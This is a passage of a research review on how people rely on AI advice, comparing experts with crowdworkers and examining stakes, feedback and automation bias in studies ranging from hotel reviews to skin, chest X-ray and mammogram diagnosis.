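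Two reviews of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output) found more experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that 12 of 41 papers (29%) tested the system with the experts it was meant for, though its methods section gives the total as 37 studies. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 57 reported what participants knew about the field. Experts took part in 35 of those 57. If none of the other 64 studies used experts, the overall share would again be 29%. The true share may be higher, though researchers who recruit experts such as doctors have good reason to report it. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported what participants knew about AI.

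The choice of participants may explain some conflicting results. In Ziadeh and Knoche's review, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested crowdworkers on questions they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with training in the field, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their work. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts a realistic task, and the other studies that did so found only weak evidence of the bias.

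This pattern suggests that people check advice more carefully when the task is familiar and matters to them. But the experts differed from the crowdworkers in training, motivation and task, and most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to make. Thirteen studies are too few to separate these causes. Experts are also susceptible, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

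### Simplified tasks and actual decisions

A change of task can reverse a result even when all participants are crowdworkers. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments with American crowdworkers, using 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients. In the simplified task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. This is one of the tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for lay participants. In the actual decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

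The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the questions.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
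| Actual decision: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual decision: correct when the AI was right (k) | 78% | 81% |
| Actual decision: correct when the AI was wrong (r) | 63% | 48% |

People doing the simplified task preferred explanations that showed similar meals, so a designer relying on that task would have chosen those, with no evidence that they also helped people catch mistakes. Even on questions where the explanation was wrong, accuracy in the simplified task was almost the same for both kinds of explanation (40% and 41%). After making actual decisions, people preferred the AI that listed ingredients. A designer who chose it on that basis would have left users catching fewer mistakes.

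Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI's output must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. A third study weakly supports this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the actual decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the simplified task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, doctors in studies that ask them to talk through their reasoning may also be more attentive than they are at work.

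The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. However, the two tasks differed in other ways. Only people doing the simplified task saw the true fat content, and they earned $2, while people doing the other task earned $5. Both experiments concerned a single low-risk topic. They show that a simplified task can favour the wrong design, but not how often this happens.

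### A meta-analysis that found no effect of participant type

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found no significant difference between experts and other participants. Each experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

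The effect sizes are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for a slight upward bias. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), although the researchers found signs of publication bias in favour of such results. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

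Vaccaro and colleagues then tested which features of the experiments were associated with gains or losses. The table compares the human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone.

| Results included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Experts | −0.23 | −0.51 to 0.04 |
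| Non-experts | −0.23 | −0.42 to −0.04 |
| Crowdworkers | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Participants who were not crowdworkers | −0.14 | −0.38 to 0.10 |

Relative skill made a large difference. Neither expertise nor being a crowdworker had a statistically significant effect, and the averages for experts and non-experts were identical.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors. Participants from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its advice. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did separately.

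The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. Even if the people classifying birds were right every time the AI was, they must have been right on at least 63% of the pictures it got wrong, because (0.90 − 0.73)/0.27 = 0.63. Both tasks drew on the same pool of participants, so a reader who knew only that they were crowdworkers could not have predicted the difference.

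The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI outperformed people in 249 of the 370 effect sizes. That may partly reflect the use of ready-made datasets, since Lai and colleagues note that people do little better than chance on some popular tasks, such as detecting deception.

### Why experts and crowdworkers are still not interchangeable

The analysis did not compare the two groups on the same tasks, so their identical averages do not show that one can substitute for the other. Some experiments tested doctors on medical images, and others tested crowdworkers on hotel reviews. Both groups could lose 0.23 for unrelated reasons, in which case the match would not help predict how crowdworkers would read the medical images.

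The measure also removes much of what expertise contributes, because it compares each combination with the better of its two members. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A doctor who is right 85% of the time alone and 84% with the AI falls one point short of the better member, as does a crowdworker who is right 55% of the time alone and 79% with the AI. Both get the same result on this measure, but with the AI the doctor makes 16 mistakes per hundred decisions and the crowdworker makes 21. Many of the experiments also reported only overall accuracy, which does not separate k from r.

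Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, which makes the result for expertise hard to interpret. Training should make a person more likely to outperform the AI, which is associated with a gain in these data. But the researchers who ran the studies may also have given experts harder cases or more accurate AI, which would cancel that advantage. Analyzing expertise and relative performance together might separate the two effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the factors they recorded interact, but they had too few studies to detect interactions.

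Results also varied widely between experiments. I² (the estimated share of variation not due to sampling error) was 97.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one result. The interval for experts runs from a medium-sized loss to slightly above zero, so experts could still differ considerably from other participants.

In the meta-analysis, experiments with experts showed the same average loss from combining people and AI as the other experiments did. This counts against the idea that people and AI combine badly in studies only because the participants are crowdworkers. Crowdworkers did somewhat worse than other participants, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

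It is also a reason not to choose participants by job title alone. Before a study, researchers could measure how well the target users do the task without help and compare that with the AI. If a stand-in is worse than the AI but the target user is better, the stand-in may show a loss where the target user would show a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to participant type. That seems unwise when the question is who catches dangerous mistakes. They also note that rare errors in radiology and bail decisions can be serious enough to justify keeping people involved.

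The relative skill of people and AI also changes over time. The experiments predate the AI systems of the past three years, which outperform people on many more tasks. Professionals who gained from working with AI in a 2021 experiment might do worse with a current system than that system would do alone.

Experts may contribute more when their role is something other than judging the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the AI's analysis of each patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. Its assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

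### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

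Results with feedback averaged g = 0.12 and those without it −0.17, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was much stronger where the AI explained its advice, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Feedback may help people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. However, the 0.30 average comes from only 24 effect sizes, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The direction of the effect still held when the researchers accounted for each of the meta-analysis's other factors in turn.

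Learning complicates the comparison between experts and lay participants. An expert has years of experience with the task but may be as new to the tool as a crowdworker, and 30 cases are unlikely to show how either would use it after six months. What they would learn in that time depends on the job. Berger, Burton and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A radiologist may get a biopsy result weeks after reading the scan, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have offended if released.

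## Experiments that raise the stakes and keep the same kind of participant

Suppose radiologists reading scans catch half of an AI's mistakes, while crowdworkers judging hotel reviews catch a fifth. The two groups differ in both training and stakes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from each. High stakes might even make people worse at catching mistakes, with training more than making up for it. Stakes here means whatever depends on a decision, including task risk and anything the participant could personally gain or lose.

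A few exceptions in the data, such as lay people doing high-stakes tasks, make it possible to separate the effects of stakes and expertise, but not precisely. When a regression estimates both effects together, a correlation of ρ between the two factors multiplies the variance of each estimate by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation between stakes and expertise (ρ) | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
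|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

If task risk and required expertise had a correlation of 0.9, a study would need about 1,050 participants to be as precise as a study of 200 in which the two were uncorrelated. The correlation among the people and tasks being compared determines the sample needed, and it can be far higher than the 0.127 across all occupations. More data also don't remove bias from other differences between the fields, such as how hard the cases are.

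Researchers can separate the effects of stakes and expertise by varying one and holding the other fixed. If they assign stakes at random among similar people doing the same task, expertise cannot explain the difference in results. Other experiments vary expertise and hold the stakes fixed.

### Putting crowdworkers' pay at risk

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, created pressure by making crowdworkers' pay depend on their mistakes. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 expected fixed pay and 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake. A mistake cost $0.80 of a possible $2 bonus on half of the reviews, and $0.10 of a possible $1 bonus on the other half.

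People with $0.80 at risk switched to right advice more often than people on fixed pay, and were just as likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. With only $0.10 at risk, people switched to right advice no more often than those on fixed pay and gave up right answers more often. The two statistically significant effects were tiny, 0.023 and −0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eighty-five people are too few for effects that small to reach significance, so the tests probably treated every decision as independent. That overstates the certainty, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

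Putting pay at risk did not improve accuracy, which was 49%, compared with 48% under fixed pay. Participants would have done as well by guessing, and several admitted to it. The researchers rejected about 75% of submissions, for reasons such as inattention and using AI to write answers. The people who remained were probably more careful than most crowdworkers, which left less room for pay to make a difference.

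A second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. High stakes no longer significantly affected how often people switched to correct advice. People with pay at risk also gave up correct answers more often than people on fixed pay, though the difference was significant only for the $0.10 reviews. Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations were too persuasive. The experiment gives little support to the claim in their abstract that high stakes improve reliance with or without explanations.

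Another paper with the same main title reports nearly the opposite result. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 crowdworkers diagnose an invented bone disease in block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while the other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI help, but they were no more accurate and accepted wrong advice more often. When the AI was wrong and their own first answer was right, the typical participant in that group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the lower-stakes group (p = 0.054).

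In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a right answer despite wrong advice, but extra time made almost no difference in the raised-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people who cannot check their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure. However, the raised-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy to keep the full bonus, while the low-stakes group needed 75%. Both groups typically gave the task the highest possible importance rating, so the warning about a fatal disease may not have made the task feel more serious.

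Larger experiments found a modest benefit from higher stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants questions about small visual details in films that their AI nearly always answered wrong. In three experiments, they randomly assigned both access to the AI and financial stakes. Participants with stakes gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Each cell below gives the result without stakes, then with them.

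| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Answered correctly, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Advice on request, with a reminder of the stakes before each question (843 people) | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

In the third experiment, everyone with AI saw advice that was almost always wrong, so their accuracy is close to r in the earlier formula. Stakes doubled that accuracy, but only to about 0.14. In the first two experiments, people with stakes asked the AI for advice less often (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, and 4.5 instead of 5.3). They were still less accurate than people who had the same stakes but no AI, who were right 33% and 27% of the time, respectively.

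Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the first experiment, people with both AI and stakes rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 but were right on only 17% of questions. Answering therefore seemed worthwhile to them, and a larger bonus would have made it seem even more so.

The largest improvement came when participants also learned whether they were right. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles with an AI available. Some received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. Among people who consulted the AI, this group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). Payment and feedback changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect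 of higher stakes from that of feedback. Feedback may account for much of the gain, because it showed people that the AI made mistakes.

These results fit the idea that higher stakes make people try harder, and that trying harder helps only those who have a way to find the right answer. If so, stakes could matter more for experts than for the lay people in these experiments.

### Stating the stakes in a label

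*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks people choose to give to AI. Participants played a manager who assigned 63 projects to either an AI or a human worker. For each project, they saw how much more or less accurate the human would be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The first experiment did not mention stakes. It recruited 344 people and kept 200 after quality checks and other exclusions. The second recruited 905 and kept 600, and labelled a third of each person's projects as low stakes, a third medium and a third high.

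The researchers estimated that it took 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy when projects had no label, 3.0 when they were labelled low stakes, 4.0 for medium and 6.1 for high. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human had to enjoy a low-stakes project about 30 points more than their usual work to make up the difference, and a high-stakes project about 61 points more. The high-stakes label led people to give more work to whichever worker was more accurate, even when that meant giving the AI projects the human would have enjoyed or giving the human unpleasant ones.

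Collins and colleagues also gave the task to 21 language models. All of them put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose, and 20 of them changed more between low and high stakes than people did. A manager who asks one of these models for advice might therefore get a stronger case for accuracy in high-stakes work than most people would make.

The experiment studied how people hand over a whole task, not how they rely on advice. Participants were shown each worker's relative accuracy and never had to spot a mistake. Each participant also saw all three labels, which made the contrast obvious and may have exaggerated its effect. The workers and clients were hypothetical, so the choices show how people think a manager should treat high-stakes work, which may differ from what they would do with a real employee.

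### Why a change of topic is not a clean change of stakes

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) found that participants relied more on AI in a medical task than in a sports task. They asked 216 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether each of 20 patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won each of 20 football matches. Participants saw the AI's answer only when it differed from their own.

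| | Cardiovascular disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right before any advice | 63% | 46% |
| AI right when the two disagreed | 53% | 69% |
| Participant switched to the AI's answer | 54% | 38% |
| Participant right after a disagreement | 50% | 46% |

After accounting for factors such as confidence and personality, people were an estimated 18 percentage points more likely to switch in the medical task. The participants' own stakes were the same in both tasks, because a correct answer earned £0.20 in each and no patient's treatment depended on it. The difference therefore may not be evidence that people rely on AI more when a subject is serious.

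Other things also changed with the topic. The researchers recruited in the United Kingdom partly because people there were likely to know something about football, so user expertise probably differed between the tasks. Participants who trusted their own view of a match more than their view of a patient would produce the same pattern, even though they were wrong about most of the matches. The advice was also less useful in the medical task, where always switching after a disagreement would have made people right only 53% of the time, compared with 69% for football.

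Staying within one field removes some of these differences. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, had 285 American adults rate advice in personal-finance vignettes that varied in stakes, uncertainty and how easily someone could verify the advice. The study used one vignette for each of the eight combinations, so a difference between high and low stakes could come from the details of a few stories. Kapadia and colleagues say they did not design the study to estimate the effect of stakes. A cleaner test keeps the case the same and changes only its consequences, as Johnson did by describing the same disease as either mild or life-threatening.

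### How well money and labels represent harm

A bonus gives the participant something to lose, but usually very little. In Haduong and Smith's high-stakes set, three mistakes were enough to lose the whole $2 bonus, and someone with 48% accuracy would make about four mistakes in eight reviews. Much larger sums may not change the results greatly. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi tasks that did not involve AI and that commonly produce errors of judgement. Raising the payment a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, increased response times by 40% but improved performance only slightly or not at all.

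Most bonuses also treat all mistakes alike. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order the biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A participant who pays the same fine for either mistake should order it only above 50%. Multiplying both fines by a hundred doesn't change that threshold, so a larger bonus doesn't bring the participant's decision closer to the doctor's. Researchers could fix this by making the fine for a missed cancer ten times the fine for an unnecessary biopsy.

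A doctor's or judge's responsibility for someone else is harder to reproduce. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel more accountable for their use of automated aids in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. The manipulation may have added little to the responsibility professionals already feel, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

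Crowdworkers may also work much faster than people whose decisions have consequences. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that participants spent about 5 to 8 seconds on each decision, and cautions that people facing high stakes would probably take longer and think more analytically. Bonuses are a reasonable way to test whether lay people try harder when they have something to lose. But bonuses, and especially labels on imaginary projects, are a poor basis for estimating how often a doctor or judge catches an AI's mistakes.

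### An experiment that varies both factors

A full design would give the same cases to experts and lay people and randomly assign low or high stakes within each group. The invented figures below show how often each group is right when the AI is wrong.

| | Low stakes | High stakes | Effect of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Effect of expertise | 0.15 | 0.25 | |

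The comparison between radiologists and crowdworkers at the start of this section gives only two values, 0.20 and 0.50. The full design shows that expertise adds 15 points at low stakes and 25 at high stakes, and that higher stakes help experts three times as much as lay users. An experiment with crowdworkers alone would therefore underestimate the effect of higher stakes on experts.

No published experiment with AI advice appears to have varied both the stakes and the participants' expertise. Haduong and Smith call for a comparison of how crowdworkers and experts respond to pressure. An early precursor, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), studied accountability in two populations using a simulated cockpit. People who considered themselves accountable showed less automation bias, but researchers cannot randomly assign how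 accountable someone feels.

Cost is one likely obstacle. With the figures in the table and one decision per person, a study would need about 650 people in each of the four groups, including 1,300 experts in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference between the two effects of stakes. Giving each person 20 cases with wrong advice would reduce this to about 33 per group if the decisions were independent, but one person's decisions are not, so the real number would be higher. The stakes would also have to feel equally high to experts and non-experts, and a $2 bonus means less to a doctor than to a crowdworker. Matching the stakes in the Nairobi experiment would mean offering each doctor more than a month's salary.

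## Experiments that give experts and non-experts the same task

Researchers have often varied expertise alone, which is easier than varying expertise and stakes together. They give people with different training the same cases and the same kind of AI advice, and the stakes are low for everyone. The groups may still differ in other ways, such as age or motivation, because researchers can't randomly assign expertise.

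### Tutors and data analysts

*AI Knows Best?*, the tutoring experiment mentioned earlier, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific. Everyone first studied guidelines on effective praise, which credits a student's effort on something specific and avoids stock phrases like "good job". Each person then judged whether tutors' replies to a student met the guidelines, with 20 replies judged without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an AI tool. The tool's advice came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers selected replies so that this advice was right on 16 of every 20.

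The table gives results without AI and with the version that showed only the AI's verdict.

| Share judged correctly | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| All replies, without AI → with AI | 70% → 70% | 71% → 74% |
| Replies the AI got right, without AI → with AI (k) | 75% → 79% | 78% → 87% |
| Replies the AI got wrong, without AI → with AI (r) | 48% → 34% | 46% → 25% |

The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which helped them because most of it was right. Even with the best version of the tool, tutors were right 73% of the time and non-tutors 77%, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Both groups would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

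The tutors seem to have been less responsive to all advice, right or wrong, so their higher r may not show an advantage of expertise. Compared with their results without AI, tutors gave a net 30% fewer right answers when the advice was wrong, and non-tutors gave 47% fewer. When the advice was right, tutors made 18% fewer mistakes and non-tutors made 40% fewer. With these values of k and r, the tutors would do better than the non-tutors only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

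The experiment is weaker evidence about expertise than its headline suggests. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the other participants, perhaps because everyone learned what they needed from the guidelines. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39. The groups clearly differed in how they relied on the AI, but the difference in its effect on their accuracy was not significant (p = 0.34). Adding written reasons to the AI's verdict made people accept more correct advice and more incorrect advice, with no significant change in accuracy. It also increased the time per decision from about 6 seconds to about 11.

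*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* examines a whole piece of work instead of single verdicts. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using the same AI agent (a system that carries out work in many steps). Participants were warned that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute measure. Without intervention, the agent built that measure from the same data it then used for prediction, which made the model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% meaningless.

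The researchers classified eight participants as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on self-reported experience. Experts more often broke the task into parts and steered the method themselves, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and let the agent decide. When reviewing the output, four experts challenged the agent's choices and no novice did. The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete, but the experts scored higher for sound method (59% against 50%) and for understanding what they had built (51% against 22%).

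However, experts made the main error nearly as often as novices. Of the 15 people who produced a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices submitted one with the meaningless accuracy figure, and none of those 11 noticed the problem. Three experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. Across all participants, understanding correlated strongly (0.73) with how much of the work the person had directed. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be.

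With 20 people and one task, these comparisons are suggestive at best. The time limit also matters, because the company had originally given job applicants several days for the assignment, and an expert given an afternoon might have found the error.

### Skin images

Many of the medical comparisons used image classifiers that newer systems have overtaken, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their findings about how doctors respond to advice may last longer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with support. Most were dermatologists (169), dermatology residents (77) or general practitioners (38). When the AI showed a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither showing only the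 probability of cancer nor showing similar images with known diagnoses improved accuracy.

People with less experience gained more, but the correlation was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains. The least experienced group changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's probabilities, compared with 15% for experts. Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis, as inferred from how quickly they answered, gained nothing on average, while unsure experts gained 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. This made sense for a classifier that was right about 80% of the time, but might not for a much better one.

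Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues then made the AI faulty by moving the highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis whenever the AI had assigned it to the right one. A median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3 points, and every experience group was vulnerable. The most experienced group had only 14 people, so the size of the experts' loss is uncertain.

Later work found the same pattern of gains. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, reports that all groups of clinicians improved with AI, dermatologists the least and non-dermatologists the most. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) tested a newer system with 41 clinicians. Accuracy rose by 17 points among the least competent, 12 among the middle group and 6 among the most competent. The AI alone was right 81% of the time and clinicians using it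 80%, so on average the clinicians added no measurable accuracy. All these results come from images with known answers. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) notes that the early studies comparing AI with dermatologists could not show whether AI advice reduces missed cancers or unnecessary procedures.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, used a harder task that was closer to diagnosing from a photograph emailed by a patient. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, who saw one image at a time and typed up to three diagnoses. The doctors then saw an AI suggestion, decided whether to use it, and learned the right answer. One version of the AI was right 47% of the time. The researchers created a second version, which was right 84% of the time, by correcting most of the first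 version's mistakes.

With the weaker AI, the share of leading diagnoses that were right rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. Whether less trained doctors gain more depends on the measure, since both groups gained nine percentage points, but primary-care physicians gained more relative to their starting accuracy (69% versus 33%). Primary-care physicians were still five points less accurate with the weaker AI than dermatologists working alone, but four points more accurate with the stronger AI.

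Wrong suggestions did little damage in this experiment, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points in each group, which could be chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. This may be partly because they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and then learned, image by image, how often the AI was wrong. They also had few correct diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could replace. When the suggestion and all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, primary-care physicians made the suggestion their leading diagnosis 14% of the time and dermatologists 10%.

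The clearest effect of expertise was for patients with dark skin. The weaker AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but it widened primary-care physicians' accuracy gap between the two by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that generalists are less able to use the AI's suggestions on dark skin because they know less about which diagnoses they can rule out. Testing the AI alone or only with dermatologists would have missed this harm.

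The screen's design mattered as much as the AI's advice. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, accuracy with AI was 12 percentage points lower among dermatologists and seven points lower among primary-care physicians. Doctors still added the suggestion to their list of diagnoses but ranked it first less often.

### X-rays and mammograms

The skin studies mostly measured gains from good advice, but Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) deliberately included bad advice in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often review such X-rays but have less training in it. Human experts had produced all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced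 radiologist.

| Diagnoses on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |

These figures imply an r of about 0.50 for radiologists and 0.38 for the other doctors. Accuracy was about 40 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists and 38 points higher among the others, so k is roughly 0.90 and 0.75. Unlike the tutors, the radiologists therefore did better both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so doctors who erred after wrong advice may have made some of those mistakes anyway.

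The variation within each group was larger than the difference between them. More than a quarter of radiologists never overcame the wrong advice, including some with good overall scores. None of the characteristics the researchers recorded, such as years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors these were. Wrong advice had the largest effect on two X-rays where the problem was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers are known to miss disease. A hospital might therefore learn more by testing each doctor on cases with known pitfalls than by looking at their qualifications.

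A follow-up study's title gives its main finding: *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). This finding concerns correct advice, so it doesn't show how the same doctors would handle wrong advice with a convincing explanation.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues made the advice harder to doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the suggestions were all right for the first ten of the 50 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The AI was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to planted mistakes, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

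Clinicians who classify a finding correctly can still follow a wrong AI estimate when they recommend what to do about it. In the experiment with 20 radiology residents, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues scored the residents' classification of each breast finding separately from their recommendation. When the AI's estimate was wrong and residents classified the finding correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19% of the time. Residents paired a wrong classification with the right recommendation in only 4% of evaluations. A study that asked only for the classification would have missed many of the harmful decisions.

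*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against choosing users by experience. It analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI. AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted who benefited, but larger AI errors predicted worse results.

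Radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they gained from it, which contradicts the common finding that weaker readers gain more. Yu and colleagues show how a study can produce that finding by accident. Suppose that two radiologists both usually have an average error of 10, but on one set of cases luck gives the first an error of 12 and the second 8. If the AI has no effect and both then return to 10, the "weaker" radiologist seems to have improved by 2 points and the "stronger" one to have worsened by 2. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

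To avoid the problem, they measured each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another, and found no significant relationship between the two. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. A study that ranks doctors by their unaided scores and compares gains on the same cases could therefore find that AI helps weak doctors most even if it helps everyone equally. Comparisons by job or years of experience, such as those in dermatology, avoid this error.

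The result suggests that, among specialists, additional years of experience do little to predict who benefits from AI. It does not show that training is irrelevant, because all these radiologists were fully trained or close to it. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests something similar, since experts and non-experts had the same average loss.

### Nurses and advice of varying quality

Most of the experiments above use one or two levels of AI accuracy. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe a method called Joint Activity Testing in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The method varies the quality of the AI's advice from case to case and reports results separately for good, middling and bad advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that an average can hide rare but disastrous failures.

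In a nursing experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with highlighted vital signs, or with both. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), which the researchers wrote for general readers, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

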